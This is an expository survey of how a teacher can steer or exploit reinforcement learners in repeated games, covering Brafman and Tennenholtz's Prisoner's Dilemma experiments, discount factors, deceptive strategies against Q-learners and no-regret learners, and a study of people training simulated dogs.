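| **Learner takes the good action** | a | b |
| **Learner takes the bad action** | c | d |

The teacher's own payoffs don't appear because Brafman and Tennenholtz ignore what the teacher loses by teaching in most of the study. They measure success by how often the learner takes the good action. Games of this size then fall into four classes.

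| Class | Learner's payoffs | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The good action pays more whatever she does | At most speed up the learning |
| Easy | The good action pays more against only one of her actions | Keep playing that action |
| Hopeless | The bad action at its worst pays more than the good action at its best | Nothing |
| Hard | c > a > d > b | Make her moves depend on the learner's |

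The ordering in the last row covers every remaining game. If the bad action has a higher payoff against each of the teacher's actions but the game isn't hopeless, then the good action against one of her actions must have a higher payoff than the bad action against the other. With those two payoffs labeled a and d, respectively, the rest of the ordering follows. If the good action is cooperating, these are the learner's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no fixed action by the teacher can get the learner to cooperate. But since a > d, she can give the learner an incentive to cooperate if she can make her own cooperation depend on the learner's.

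### The learner's state as the teacher's environment

A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, the decision maker observes the current state and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In reinforcement learning the decision maker is usually the learner, but Brafman and Tennenholtz give that role to the teacher. The state is then the learner's internal state, meaning everything that determines how it will choose next.

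For a simple learner, that state may be just two Q-values, which determine the probability that the learner cooperates. The learner's payoff depends on its own move and the teacher's, and it changes one of the Q-values, which gives the next state. The teacher's reward in each state is the probability that the learner cooperates there. She discounts these rewards by a factor of her own because she doesn't know how long the game will last and slightly prefers early success.

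Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the best policy in this decision process is also the best way to teach, given three assumptions. The learner's next state must depend only on its present state and the two players' moves. Its choice of move may be random, but the probabilities must depend only on its state. The teacher must also know that state.

The teacher could meet the third assumption without looking inside the learner, by running a copy that starts with the same Q-values and goes through the same rounds. But the copy must also use the same update rule, so if the learner looks ahead, she needs to know its discount factor γ as well as its learning rate. With the wrong γ, the copy's Q-values will gradually diverge from the learner's. The theorem therefore gives no usable policy to a teacher who doesn't know γ. An outside analyst who does know γ can still use the theorem to work out the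 most influence any teacher could have, because no teacher can do better than the optimal policy.

### A learner that ignores the future

The first experiments used the "blind" learner, which has no memory and no discount factor. After each round, it moves the Q-value of its chosen action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received.

Later punishment is useless against such a learner, so the teacher has to make defection yield a low payoff in the round in which it happens. To do this, she has to match the learner's move, defecting when it defects and cooperating when it cooperates. Suppose she matches it in a fraction x of rounds, whichever move it makes. With the usual payoffs, the learner then earns an average of 10x − 13(1 − x) from cooperating and −6x + 13(1 − x) from defecting. Cooperation has the higher average payoff if 42x > 26, so she must match the learner more than about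 62% of the time.

Both players move at once, so the teacher can only do this by predicting the learner's action. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs of Q-values into about 40,000 states and computed an approximately optimal policy, which took 12 hours on a 1990s workstation. At temperatures of 1 or below, where the learner nearly always takes the action with the higher Q-value, the policy brought cooperation close to 100%. The results changed abruptly at a temperature of around 2.5, and at high temperatures cooperation tends towards 50%, because the learner chooses almost at random. Exploration hurts this teacher because she is usually cooperating when the learner defects unexpectedly, which earns the learner a payoff of 13.

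They also tried two teachers that have no model of the learner. Tit-for-tat uses the learner's last move as a prediction of its next one, and the results were poor. If the learner chooses its moves at random with fixed probabilities, its last move doesn't help predict its next, so defecting keeps its advantage. When the learner switches from defecting to cooperating, tit-for-tat defects in that round, so the learner gets −13 for its first attempt at cooperating.

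A more lenient version, which defects only after two defections in a row, did better. It lets the learner gain from a single defection because this can do less harm than punishing the learner when it cooperates, which might discourage it from cooperating again. The results were still disappointing. At some temperatures it did better than replacing the teacher with a second blind learner, but at others it did worse. Two blind learners reached nearly 80% cooperation at low temperatures, though they never settled on mutual cooperation.

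### A learner that values the future

The second learner is an ordinary Q-learner with γ = 0.9 that remembers the last pair of moves. Describing its state fully takes nine numbers, eight for the Q-values and one for the last pair of moves. Dividing these as finely as before would give about 10¹⁸ states. If computing time grew in proportion, the 12-hour calculation would take more than 30 billion years.

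Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore went back to tit-for-tat, and this time it worked very well. Cooperation rose with temperature and was almost 100% at temperatures above 3.

A teacher playing tit-for-tat no longer has to guess what the learner is about to do. When it defects, she defects in the next round, so the learner can only get −6 or −13 in that round. Because γ is 0.9, most of this loss counts against the earlier defection. If γ were 0, none of it would, and tit-for-tat would again be only a poor way of predicting the learner.

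Exploration, which ruined the teaching of blind learners, helps here. A Q-learner has to cooperate twice in a row after a defection to find out that this restores the payoffs of 10. If it rarely explores, it can get stuck alternating between cooperating when the teacher defects and defecting when she cooperates, which earns it −13 and 13 in turn. The Q-value of that defection settles at about 6.8, while cooperating instead, which the learner has never tried, keeps its initial value of 0. At a very low temperature, the learner may never discover that two cooperations in a row would be far better.

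Once the Q-learner has learned the correct values, exploration reduces its payoff only slightly. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is worth 23γ − 3 more than defecting when the teacher is about to cooperate, and 23γ − 7 more when she is about to defect. At γ = 0.9 these differences are 17.7 and 13.7, so the learner cooperates about 99% of the time at a temperature of 3. At much higher temperatures its choices would become more random again.

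In another set of runs, tit-for-tat produced less cooperation than a second Q-learner put in the teacher's place, probably because the learner had so little time to experiment. The temperature started at 75 and fell by roughly a tenth each round, so it was below 3 after 33 rounds, and it eventually levelled off at 0.5. Giving the learner a longer memory also made teaching less effective. Tit-for-tat responds only to the last round, so the extra memory multiplies the situations to learn about without adding useful information.

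The blind learner lacks both a memory and a discount factor, so the contrast between the two 1996 learners can't be credited entirely to patience. Memory alone can evidently make a large difference. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied strategies that lead a Q-learner instead of just adapting to it. One of them, Godfather, acts like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to slides from AT&T Labs-Research, where Littman and Stone worked, Godfather averaged 2.9 points a round against a Q-learner that remembered one round and 1.4 against one with no memory, in a game that pays 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

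### Predicting when tit-for-tat will work

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the discount factor γ. Brafman and Tennenholtz gave every learner a one-round memory, varied γ and the payoffs, and tried to predict from these whether tit-for-tat would succeed.

They make their prediction by looking one round ahead. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability p, which changes little from one round to the next. A tit-for-tat teacher copies the learner's previous move, so she also cooperates with probability p in the current round. The learner's current move then determines her move in the next round.

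| | Expected payoff this round | Expected payoff next round |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates now** | pa + (1 − p)b | pa + (1 − p)c |
| **Learner defects now** | pc + (1 − p)d | pb + (1 − p)d |

The next round counts γ times as much as this one, and the formula ignores everything after it. At the start the learner has no preference, so p is ½. Doubling the difference between the two rows to remove the fractions gives

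DIF = a + b + γ(a + c) − [c + d + γ(b + d)]

If DIF is positive, an undecided learner should start to favour cooperation. Brafman and Tennenholtz ran tit-for-tat against the learner for 10,000 rounds, lowering the learner's temperature over time, and averaged 100 runs for each combination of payoffs and discount factor. The learner cooperated less than 20% of the time in almost all combinations with DIF below 0, and more than 65% of the time in most combinations with DIF above 8. Between 0 and 8, DIF predicted the cooperation rate poorly.

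For the standard payoffs, DIF = 42γ − 10, which passes 0 at γ = 0.238 and reaches 8 at γ = 0.429. The table compares this with the best response of a learner that already knows how tit-for-tat works.

| γ | DIF | What the 1996 results suggest | Best response to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.8 | Little cooperation | Always defect |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | Little cooperation | Repeat its own last move |
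| 0.3 | 2.6 | Hard to predict | Repeat its own last move |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | Hard to predict | Always cooperate |
| 0.9 | 27.8 | Mostly cooperation | Always cooperate |

DIF also equals (19γ − 3) + (23γ − 7). The first bracket is zero at γ = 0.158, where staying in cooperation becomes worthwhile for an optimal learner, and the second is zero at γ = 0.304, where returning to it does, so DIF is zero somewhere between these two thresholds. By this measure, the Q-learners became reliably teachable only at a γ of about 0.43, higher than the 0.304 at which an optimal learner would return to cooperation.

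The uncertain zone may arise because chance differences in early play reinforce themselves. If we keep p in the calculation, cooperating looks better when γ(19 + 4p) > 7 − 4p. A learner that has come to defect almost all the time needs γ above 0.368 to return to cooperation, while one that has come to cooperate will keep doing so with γ as low as 0.130. Between those values, two identical learners could settle into opposite habits because of their first few dozen moves.

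The cut-off of 8 may not apply to other games, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten would multiply DIF by ten but leave every patience threshold unchanged.

A teacher who doesn't know γ can't calculate DIF. With the standard payoffs and a uniform prior on γ, she has a 57% chance of facing a learner with DIF above 8, a 24% chance of one below 0, and a 19% chance of one in between. She can play tit-for-tat and see what happens, but if the learner keeps defecting, it may be impatient, or it may have stopped exploring too early.

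### First shirk, then work

In the last experiment, the teacher's own effort also matters. Two agents push a block along a path for 10,000 rounds, and in each round each agent chooses to push hard or gently. They get 3 each if both push hard and 1 each if both push gently. If only one pushes hard, it gets 2 and the other gets 6. The teacher wants the block to go as far as possible.

This game is easy by the earlier classification. If the teacher always pushes gently, the learner gets 2 for pushing hard and 1 for pushing gently, so it learns to push hard. But then only the learner pushes hard, so there can be at most 10,000 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000.

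Brafman and Tennenholtz had the teacher push gently for a certain number of rounds, until the learner was used to pushing hard, and then push hard herself. With the right switching point, this produced far more hard pushes than the simpler method could. The result was very sensitive to the switching point and changed sharply near the best value. Two learners left to themselves made only 7,618 hard pushes.

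Once the teacher has switched, the learner could get 6 a round by pushing gently, but it keeps pushing hard for 3. This happens because its learning rate is only 0.001. Patience plays no part, since this is a blind learner. If it values pushing hard at 3 and pushing gently at 1, it has to try pushing gently about 510 times before it rates pushing gently higher. At a learning rate of 0.1, five tries would be enough. A teacher who wants to profit from an outdated estimate therefore needs to know how quickly the learner will correct it.

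### Later experiments with different discount factors

The most direct later evidence on patience comes from Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*. They had pairs of Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma at four values of the discount factor γ and compared them with pairs of people. Each player got 25 for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. For people, who can't be assigned a discount factor, γ was the probability that the game would continue for another round. The Q-learners had a one-round memory and a learning rate of 0.15, and their reported cooperation rates are averages over 1,000 pairs after training.

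| Reward for mutual cooperation | Players | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Q-learners | 0% | 0% | 9% | 38% |
| 32 | People | 8% | 19% | 36% | 52% |
| 40 | Q-learners | 0% | 0.4% | 39% | 55% |
| 40 | People | 21% | 60% | 80% | 83% |
| 48 | Q-learners | 3% | 31% | 66% | 60% |
| 48 | People | 45% | 68% | 89% | 88% |

Patience made a large difference to the Q-learners, but it often wasn't enough to make them cooperate. With a reward of 40, the patience threshold under grim trigger is 0.4, yet Q-learners with γ = 0.75 almost never cooperated. An observer who attributed their defection to impatience would conclude that γ was below 0.4. With people, she could overestimate γ instead. With a reward of 32 and γ = 0.5, no threat can make cooperation worthwhile for a player who cares only about these payoffs, but people still cooperated 8% of the time.

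More exploration raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others. Kasberger and colleagues repeated the simulations after raising the expected number of random tries of each action in each state from 20 to 1,000. At γ = 0.95, cooperation rose from 55% to 85% with a reward of 40, slightly above the human rate, but fell from 38% to 8% with a reward of 32. In 1996, exploration had helped a learner find out how a fixed teacher responded, whereas here each learner was exploring against another learner whose behaviour kept changing.

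The cooperation rate falls from 66% to 60% in the bottom rows because many of the Q-learners had learned a policy of cooperating only after a round in which both players defected. Two such learners alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. This policy became more common as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which lowered the cooperation rate even though the learners were more patient.

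Keeping the same partner also mattered. When Kasberger and colleagues regularly reshuffled the pairs within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. They note that reshuffling required longer training, which may explain part of the difference.

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) varied both the learning rate and the discount factor γ in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*. As in the studies of players with reputations, cooperation was high only if γ was high and the learning rate was low. But with a low learning rate, even short-sighted learners maintained some cooperation.

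The cooperative pairs in that study mostly behaved as if they were playing win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. After a single defection, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the discount factor above which this strategy is a best response to itself, provided there is little exploration. With Brafman and Tennenholtz's payoffs, that threshold is 3/16, the same as for one round of punishment. In simulations comparing γ = 0.9 with γ = 0.2, *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) also found that two learners can sustain win-stay, lose-shift only if the discount factor is high enough.

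Q-learners may never start cooperating, however patient they are. The proof in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* starts with two copies of a learner that always defect and share one set of Q-values, and it requires their initial estimate of cooperation to be optimistic. As they keep defecting, the Q-value of defection falls until cooperation looks better, and both switch in the same round. If the initial estimate is too low, they never switch.

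Tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself in this analysis, but a teacher can still use it because she chooses it for its effect on the learner.

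## Raising a learner's expectations and then breaking them

In the block-pushing experiment, the learner ignored the future, and the teacher gained because it was slow to detect that she had changed her behaviour. A teacher can exploit a learner that looks ahead in a similar way, by rewarding an action until the learner expects the reward and then withholding it. This changes only the learner's estimate of what it will receive, not its discount factor γ.

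### An unpaid promise

Suppose a learner can either work or stay idle. Working costs it k = 2 at once and leads to a payday one round later, when the teacher pays R = 10. Staying idle earns nothing. If V is the learner's estimate of what payday is worth, the value of working is

−k + γV

and the learner works as long as V is above k/γ. After a long run of paid jobs, V is close to 10. Now the teacher stops paying. By the usual Q-learning update, each unpaid payday multiplies V by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, V falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3, and the learner quits once V is down to k/γ.

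| Discount factor | Value of working at V = 10 | V at which the learner quits | Unpaid jobs before it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.22 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The teacher gets 15 free jobs from the most patient of these learners, which loses 30 by doing them. She gets none from the learner with γ = 0.2, because it values a payment of 10 one round away at only 2, which just covers the cost of working.

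This simplified example assumes that the learner never explores, that V covers the payment but nothing after it, and that the value of working adjusts as soon as V changes. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of working is a separate Q-value that moves only a tenth of the way towards −2 + γV after each job. It lags behind V, so the learner would do 28 unpaid jobs at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.5. Exploration would make the learner skip some of these jobs and try working again after it had quit.

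The learning rate matters more here than the discount factor. In the simplified example, a learner with γ = 0.9 does 150 unpaid jobs at α = 0.01 and only 3 at α = 0.5, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds one job. This also limits what the teacher can learn about γ from when the learner quits. If she knows that α is 0.1, she can infer from nine unpaid jobs that γ is between about 0.46 and 0.52. But a learner with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.16 would also quit after nine.

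### Is cheating cheaper than paying?

Patient learners are easier to cheat, and they are also cheaper to employ honestly. An honest teacher has to pay just over k/γ for each job, which is about 2.23 at γ = 0.9, a little over 4 at γ = 0.5, and a little over 10 at γ = 0.2.

Cheating can cost the teacher more than honesty, because she first has to pay to raise the learner's expectations. Suppose she has been paying a learner with γ = 0.9 the honest wage of 2.23, and starts paying 10 so that she can cheat it later. After 20 jobs V is about 9, and she has spent about 155 more than the honest wage would have cost. The learner then does 14 unpaid jobs, which saves her only about 31, so she ends up much worse off than if she had stayed honest.

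She can't avoid this because of the update rule. Each payday changes V by α times the difference between the payment and V. Over many jobs these changes nearly cancel, so her average payment must be close to the average of V. The learner works only while V is above k/γ, so her average payment can't stay below the honest wage for long. She gains from breaking the promise only if raising the learner's expectations cost her little, for example because an earlier teacher paid well or the learner's designer set its initial estimates too high.

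A longer memory makes the deception larger but no more profitable. Suppose V is the plain average of all past payments. After 100 payments of 10, a learner with γ = 0.9 would do 350 unpaid jobs. The teacher has then paid 1,000 for 450 jobs, or 2.22 each, which again equals the honest wage.

### A worker with a third choice

The teacher can do better than by paying the honest wage if the learner can fall back on an option between working and quitting. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an employer pays a worker only when a project succeeds, and a success is worth 1 to the employer.

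| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

If the employer never changes her offer, she can earn at most 1/3 a round. She can earn this by paying either 1/3 per success, which is just enough to motivate moderate effort, or 2/3, which is just enough to motivate high effort.

Suppose the worker always chooses the effort level that would have earned it the most in total so far. For the first half of the game, the employer pays slightly over 2/3, gets high effort, and keeps about 1/3 a round. Then she stops paying. Moderate and high effort have about the same totals at this point, but without pay high effort loses 1/2 a round and moderate effort loses only 1/6. The worker therefore switches to moderate effort and continues until the last round, when the total for moderate effort reaches zero. The employer earns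 1/2 a round in the second half without paying anything. Her average over the game is 5/12 a round, a quarter more than the best fixed offer could earn her.

Her generous payments for high effort had also improved the record of moderate effort, because the worker would have been paid for moderate effort too, despite not choosing it. She uses up this advantage in the second half. In the wage example, the learner had no third action whose record could be improved this way.

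The employer has to know when the game will end. If it stops halfway, she has gained nothing. If it runs longer than she planned and she still doesn't pay, the worker stops making any effort, and by the time the game is 25% longer, she has earned no more than a fixed offer would have brought. Guruganesh and colleagues prove more generally that if the employer knows only that the length lies between some minimum and a multiple of it, the advantage she can guarantee shrinks towards zero as that multiple grows, though some advantage remains for any given multiple. A known last round, which undermines cooperation in the standard theory, therefore helps a player who plans to deceive.

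The worker in this example doesn't discount or look ahead. It misjudges what the employer will pay in the current round, so she can exploit it however impatient it is. The unpaid promise, by contrast, works only on a learner that values the next round.

### Learners that count past moves

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mistake more generally. It considers count-based learners, whose choices depend only on how often the teacher has used each action, either in the whole game or in the last m rounds. The main example is Empirical Risk Minimization (ERM), which picks the action that would have earned the most against the teacher's past moves. That would be the right choice if she drew her moves at random with fixed probabilities.

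They measure success by the *deception bonus*, the most the teacher can earn over the whole game minus what her Stackelberg value would give her over the same number of rounds. That value is more modest here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because she can announce only a fixed action or a fixed random mix of actions, and cannot make threats that depend on the learner's moves.

In one of their games, the bonus keeps growing with the number of rounds. Each cell gives the teacher's payoff first, and ε is a tiny positive number.

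| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher plays a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, ε |
| **Teacher plays b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, ε |

The learner wants to match the teacher's move, and c is a safe choice if it can't predict her. Her best announcement is to play a and b with equal probability, but the learner then chooses c and she gets 0. Against ERM, she can do better by alternating b, a, b, a. When she has played a and b equally often, the learner plays c, and she plays b and gets 0. This puts b one ahead, so the learner expects b and plays it, and she plays a and wins 1. The counts are then equal again, so she wins 1 in every second round for as long as the game lasts, and she doesn't need to know when it will end.

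In another of their games the bonus is zero, because one of the learner's actions is best whatever the teacher does. Defecting is such an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so ERM defects whatever the counts are, and the teacher can do no better than defect too.

To find the typical bonus against ERM, Ahmadi and colleagues averaged it over 500 games with random payoffs for each setting. The bonus was substantial in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and it rose with the number of actions. It was consistently low in general-sum games, which don't have that restriction. The researchers suggest that a random general-sum game often has an outcome that suits both players, which leaves less to gain from deception.

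### How hard it is to plan a deception

A teacher facing a count-based learner can ignore the order of her past moves, because the learner responds only to how many times she has played each action. If she has two actions and plans 100 rounds, she has to consider about 5,000 possible combinations of counts instead of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. For each combination, Ahmadi and colleagues' method works out the most she could have earned on the way there, using the results for combinations with one fewer move. With ten actions, however, there are about 47 trillion combinations.

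The best plan can also be very long. In one game, the teacher has only five actions and earns nothing until the learner makes a particular move, and she needs 12,900 rounds of preparation to induce it.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, even in zero-sum games, it is NP-hard to find a plan against ERM that gets within any constant factor of the best payoff. This means that no efficient method works for all such games unless a large class of notoriously difficult problems has one too. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. Each of the teacher's moves sets a variable to true or false, and the learner exposes itself to a huge loss only after her moves have solved the puzzle. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) had earlier shown that the problem is hard in games that aren't zero-sum.

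This gives a learner in a small game little protection, because the hard cases have many actions. A teacher who can't find the best deception may also still find a profitable one, such as alternating between two moves.

### Deceiving a learner whose rule is unknown

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a teacher who doesn't know the learner's rule but has a list of candidates, all count-based with a memory of m rounds. If the rules are deterministic, she can make m moves to which two candidates would respond differently, use the learner's response to rule out at least one, and repeat. If the learner randomizes, a single response gives her little evidence about which rule it uses.

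The algorithm for the general case looks for a sequence of moves with a high payoff, without trying to identify the learner's rule. For each candidate rule, the teacher computes a sequence of 2m moves. The first m moves fill the learner's memory, and she chooses the whole sequence to maximise her payoff over the last m moves if that candidate is the true rule. Choosing among these sequences is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each option has an unknown average payoff. Standard algorithms for it try every option and gradually concentrate on those with the highest payoffs. If a sequence designed for the wrong candidate gives a high payoff, she can keep using it.

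With N candidates and T rounds, she can expect at least half of the best possible payoff against the actual learner, minus a loss of order √(NmT) + m. She is sure of only half because she uses every other block of m rounds to set up the next one. With 10 candidates and m = 5, the square root is about 700 after 10,000 rounds (7% of T) and 7,000 after a million (0.7%). The proof assumes that her payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that she has a "blank" action, which few real games include, that gives both players zero and clears the learner's memory when she plays it m times.

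A teacher might be able to treat a list of candidate discount factors in the same way. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a Q-learner's choices depend on its Q-values, which reflect the order of events and the learner's own past moves. In the wage example, the teacher could list 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 as possible values of γ, compute the honest wage for each (just over 2.22, 4 and 6.67), and try each wage for a block of jobs. A short list may be enough, since learners with similar discount factors usually behave alike.

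The main obstacle is that each trial affects the next. At α = 0.1, an old estimate takes 44 paydays to lose 99% of its weight, so the blocks would have to be long. A learner that quits after a low offer and doesn't explore will never discover a later, higher offer, so the teacher should probably start with the highest wage and work down. This is only an extrapolation from Ahmadi and colleagues' result, and it would have to be proved or at least simulated before a teacher could rely on it.

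### Learners with no regret

ERM is unusually easy to exploit because it is deterministic. If we remove c from the matching game above, the teacher always knows whether the learner will play a or b, so she wins 1 in every round. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every deterministic rule has this weakness. An opponent who can predict the learner's choices can make each one earn nothing, while some other action would have earned the maximum at least half the time.

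Learners that randomize can avoid this. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the teacher's actual moves. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero over a long game, whatever the teacher does. Hedge, one such learner, is more likely to play an action the more that action would have earned so far.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a teacher can earn against such a learner. Under mild assumptions, she can always get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg value per round by repeating a fixed random choice of action. She can't do noticeably better over a long game if the game is zero-sum or if the learner has only two actions. The two-action result resembles the wage example, where cheating never beat the honest wage for long. The zero-sum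 result doesn't contradict Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments, in which deception helped the teacher most in zero-sum games, because their learner used ERM, which doesn't have the no-regret property.

With three actions, a no-regret learner can lose a lot. Deng and colleagues give this example, where the teacher's payoff is again listed first and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
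|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, ε is 0.01, and the learner is *mean-based*, meaning that, like Hedge, it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best action's. The teacher plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The totals for Left, Mid and Right are then 5, −500 and 0, so the learner has been playing Left. She then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round and falls behind Right after about five rounds. Mid is now the best reply and gains 1 a round, but it starts from −500 and catches up with Right only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half. The teacher earns 2 a round during that time, or about 1 a round over the entire game, compared with her Stackelberg value of 0.

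The learner earns about 0 in total, and its best single action would also have earned 0, so its regret is about 0. But the teacher has led it into a situation that no fixed strategy of hers would have produced, in which the learner's best reply has a large accumulated deficit. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes such detours as the reason a plan that changes over time can beat a fixed commitment.

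The teacher needs to know a lot to do this. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies a teacher who doesn't know the learner's payoffs and must infer them from its choices. A mean-based learner responds to the teacher's average behaviour over the whole game, so the teacher can test its response to a new mix only by shifting that average. If she has played Top in 30% of 1,000 rounds, she must play it 400 more times in a row to bring the average to 50%. If she has played it in 30% of 10,000 rounds, she must play it 4,000 more times.

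Because of this slowness, the number of rounds a teacher needs even to approximate her Stackelberg value may grow exponentially with the number of the learner's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a faster method that makes small adjustments and stops when no further small change would help her much, but it may miss a better strategy that is very different. A long memory thus makes a learner harder to understand, though easier to exploit once the teacher understands it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how predictions from a trained model could help a teacher who also doesn't know the payoffs approximate her Stackelberg strategy efficiently.

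The number of learners also affects how much the teacher can earn. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the teacher earns less than her Stackelberg value.

### Small gains in zero-sum games, and the effect of noise

In a zero-sum game, the teacher's gain per round against a no-regret learner becomes negligible, but the total gain can still grow. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, worked out the teacher's best play against Hedge when each player has two actions, neither of which is always best. The teacher repeats a cycle of moves until a short final stretch, and the cycle's length depends only on the payoffs.

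How much she gains depends on the learner's learning rate, η. This is similar to α in Q-learning, but it controls how strongly the totals so far affect the learner's choices. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how to force regret on a common family of such learners. The regret is of order 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger, where T is the number of rounds. The learner can't choose η to make both small. Over 10,000 rounds, both are 100 at η = 0.01, while at η = 0.1 they are 10 and 1,000. Even with the best choice of η, the forced regret grows like the square root of T.

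A real learner may have inaccurate records of what its actions would have earned. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that this noise generally doesn't make the learner unpredictable enough to protect it. In the paper's example, a goalkeeper uses a penalty taker's record to learn which way to dive. The kicker can profit from how slowly the goalkeeper abandons bad choices, which of several equally good choices the goalkeeper settles on, or how the goalkeeper reacts to each kick.

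If the learner's errors average out to zero and have finite variance, and the learning rate falls like one over the square root of the round number, the gain can still grow like √T, as it does without noise. This mainly requires that the average behaviour the learner settles into leaves the teacher something to exploit.

Noise helps the learner in one case, when errors accumulate over time and the learning rate falls slowly. The learner then almost always picks the action that the accumulated errors favour, and it barely reacts to the teacher's moves. In a simple matching game with a learning rate that falls like t^(−1/4), the teacher's gain over T rounds grows like √T instead of T^(3/4). Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 instead of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

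These results assume that the teacher knows the learner's update rule, though she doesn't have to see the noise itself.

### Learning rules that leave no bonus

The lasting gain disappears in every game of the kind Deng and colleagues study if the learner keeps its *swap regret* low, which is a stricter requirement than keeping ordinary regret low. Swap regret measures, for each action separately, how much more the learner would have earned by playing another action every time it played that one. In their three-action game, replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner nearly 500 more, so its swap regret is large even though its ordinary regret is almost zero.

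Deng and colleagues prove that a teacher can't earn noticeably more than her Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. In the rounds where such a learner plays Right, Right must be close to the best reply to the teacher's average behaviour in those rounds, or the learner would have swap regret. The teacher's average payoff in those rounds therefore can't be much above what she could have earned by announcing that behaviour in advance. The same argument applies to Left and Mid. When the learner has only two actions, no regret already implies no swap regret, which is why the teacher needed the learner to have a third.

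Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner is protected because, when it switches to Right, it starts a fresh record for the rounds in which it plays Right. The old deficit of −500 against Mid isn't in that record, so the new record soon shows that Mid is better. A standard construction turns any ordinary no-regret algorithm into such a learner.

But the protection can take a long time to arrive. Hartline describes a game in which the teacher's Stackelberg value is 0, but the learner gives up only 0.01 by choosing an action that earns the teacher 1. The teacher can earn 0.5 a round while the learner's average swap regret is still 0.005. Hartline also notes that games with private information and games with several moves in sequence need stronger conditions. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) analyse learners whose payoffs depend on something only they know in *Strategizing against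 Learners in Bayesian Games*.

A learner may be better off without this protection. Guruganesh and colleagues show that in some contract problems, a mean-based worker and the employer who exploits it both earn more than they would under the best fixed contract. With a no-swap-regret worker, the employer would have no reason to offer anything other than that fixed contract.

A learner whose average regret shrinks to zero would also be hard to teach in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each time it cooperates, its regret relative to always defecting grows by at least 3, the smallest immediate gain from defecting. It must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely, even against tit-for-tat. This measure of regret holds the teacher's moves fixed, even though she would have moved differently if the learner had. The teacher can't use a promise about the next round to cheat such a learner or to teach it to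 cooperate.

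## People who train Q-learners without knowing their discount factor

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well people who are not experts in Q-learning can train Q-learners. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), they asked participants to reward and punish a simulated dog without telling them its discount factor.

Rewarding a learner directly gives a teacher more power than playing a game with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she can choose only between two payoffs for the learner's move, and must choose before seeing it. A dog trainer sees the move first and can then give any reward on her scale. But the dog's Q-values still include discounted future rewards, and people who overlook them when training the dog may well overlook them in a repeated game too.

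### Training a simulated dog

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to train three dogs, one after another. Each dog walked left or right along a row of four tiles, with its house beyond the right-hand end. It started on the tile next to the house and returned to that tile whenever it entered the house. After every step, the participant gave feedback between −1 and 1 on a slider, or did nothing, which counted as 0. Training succeeded as soon as the dog's policy was to go right from all four tiles, and failed if this took more than 40 steps.

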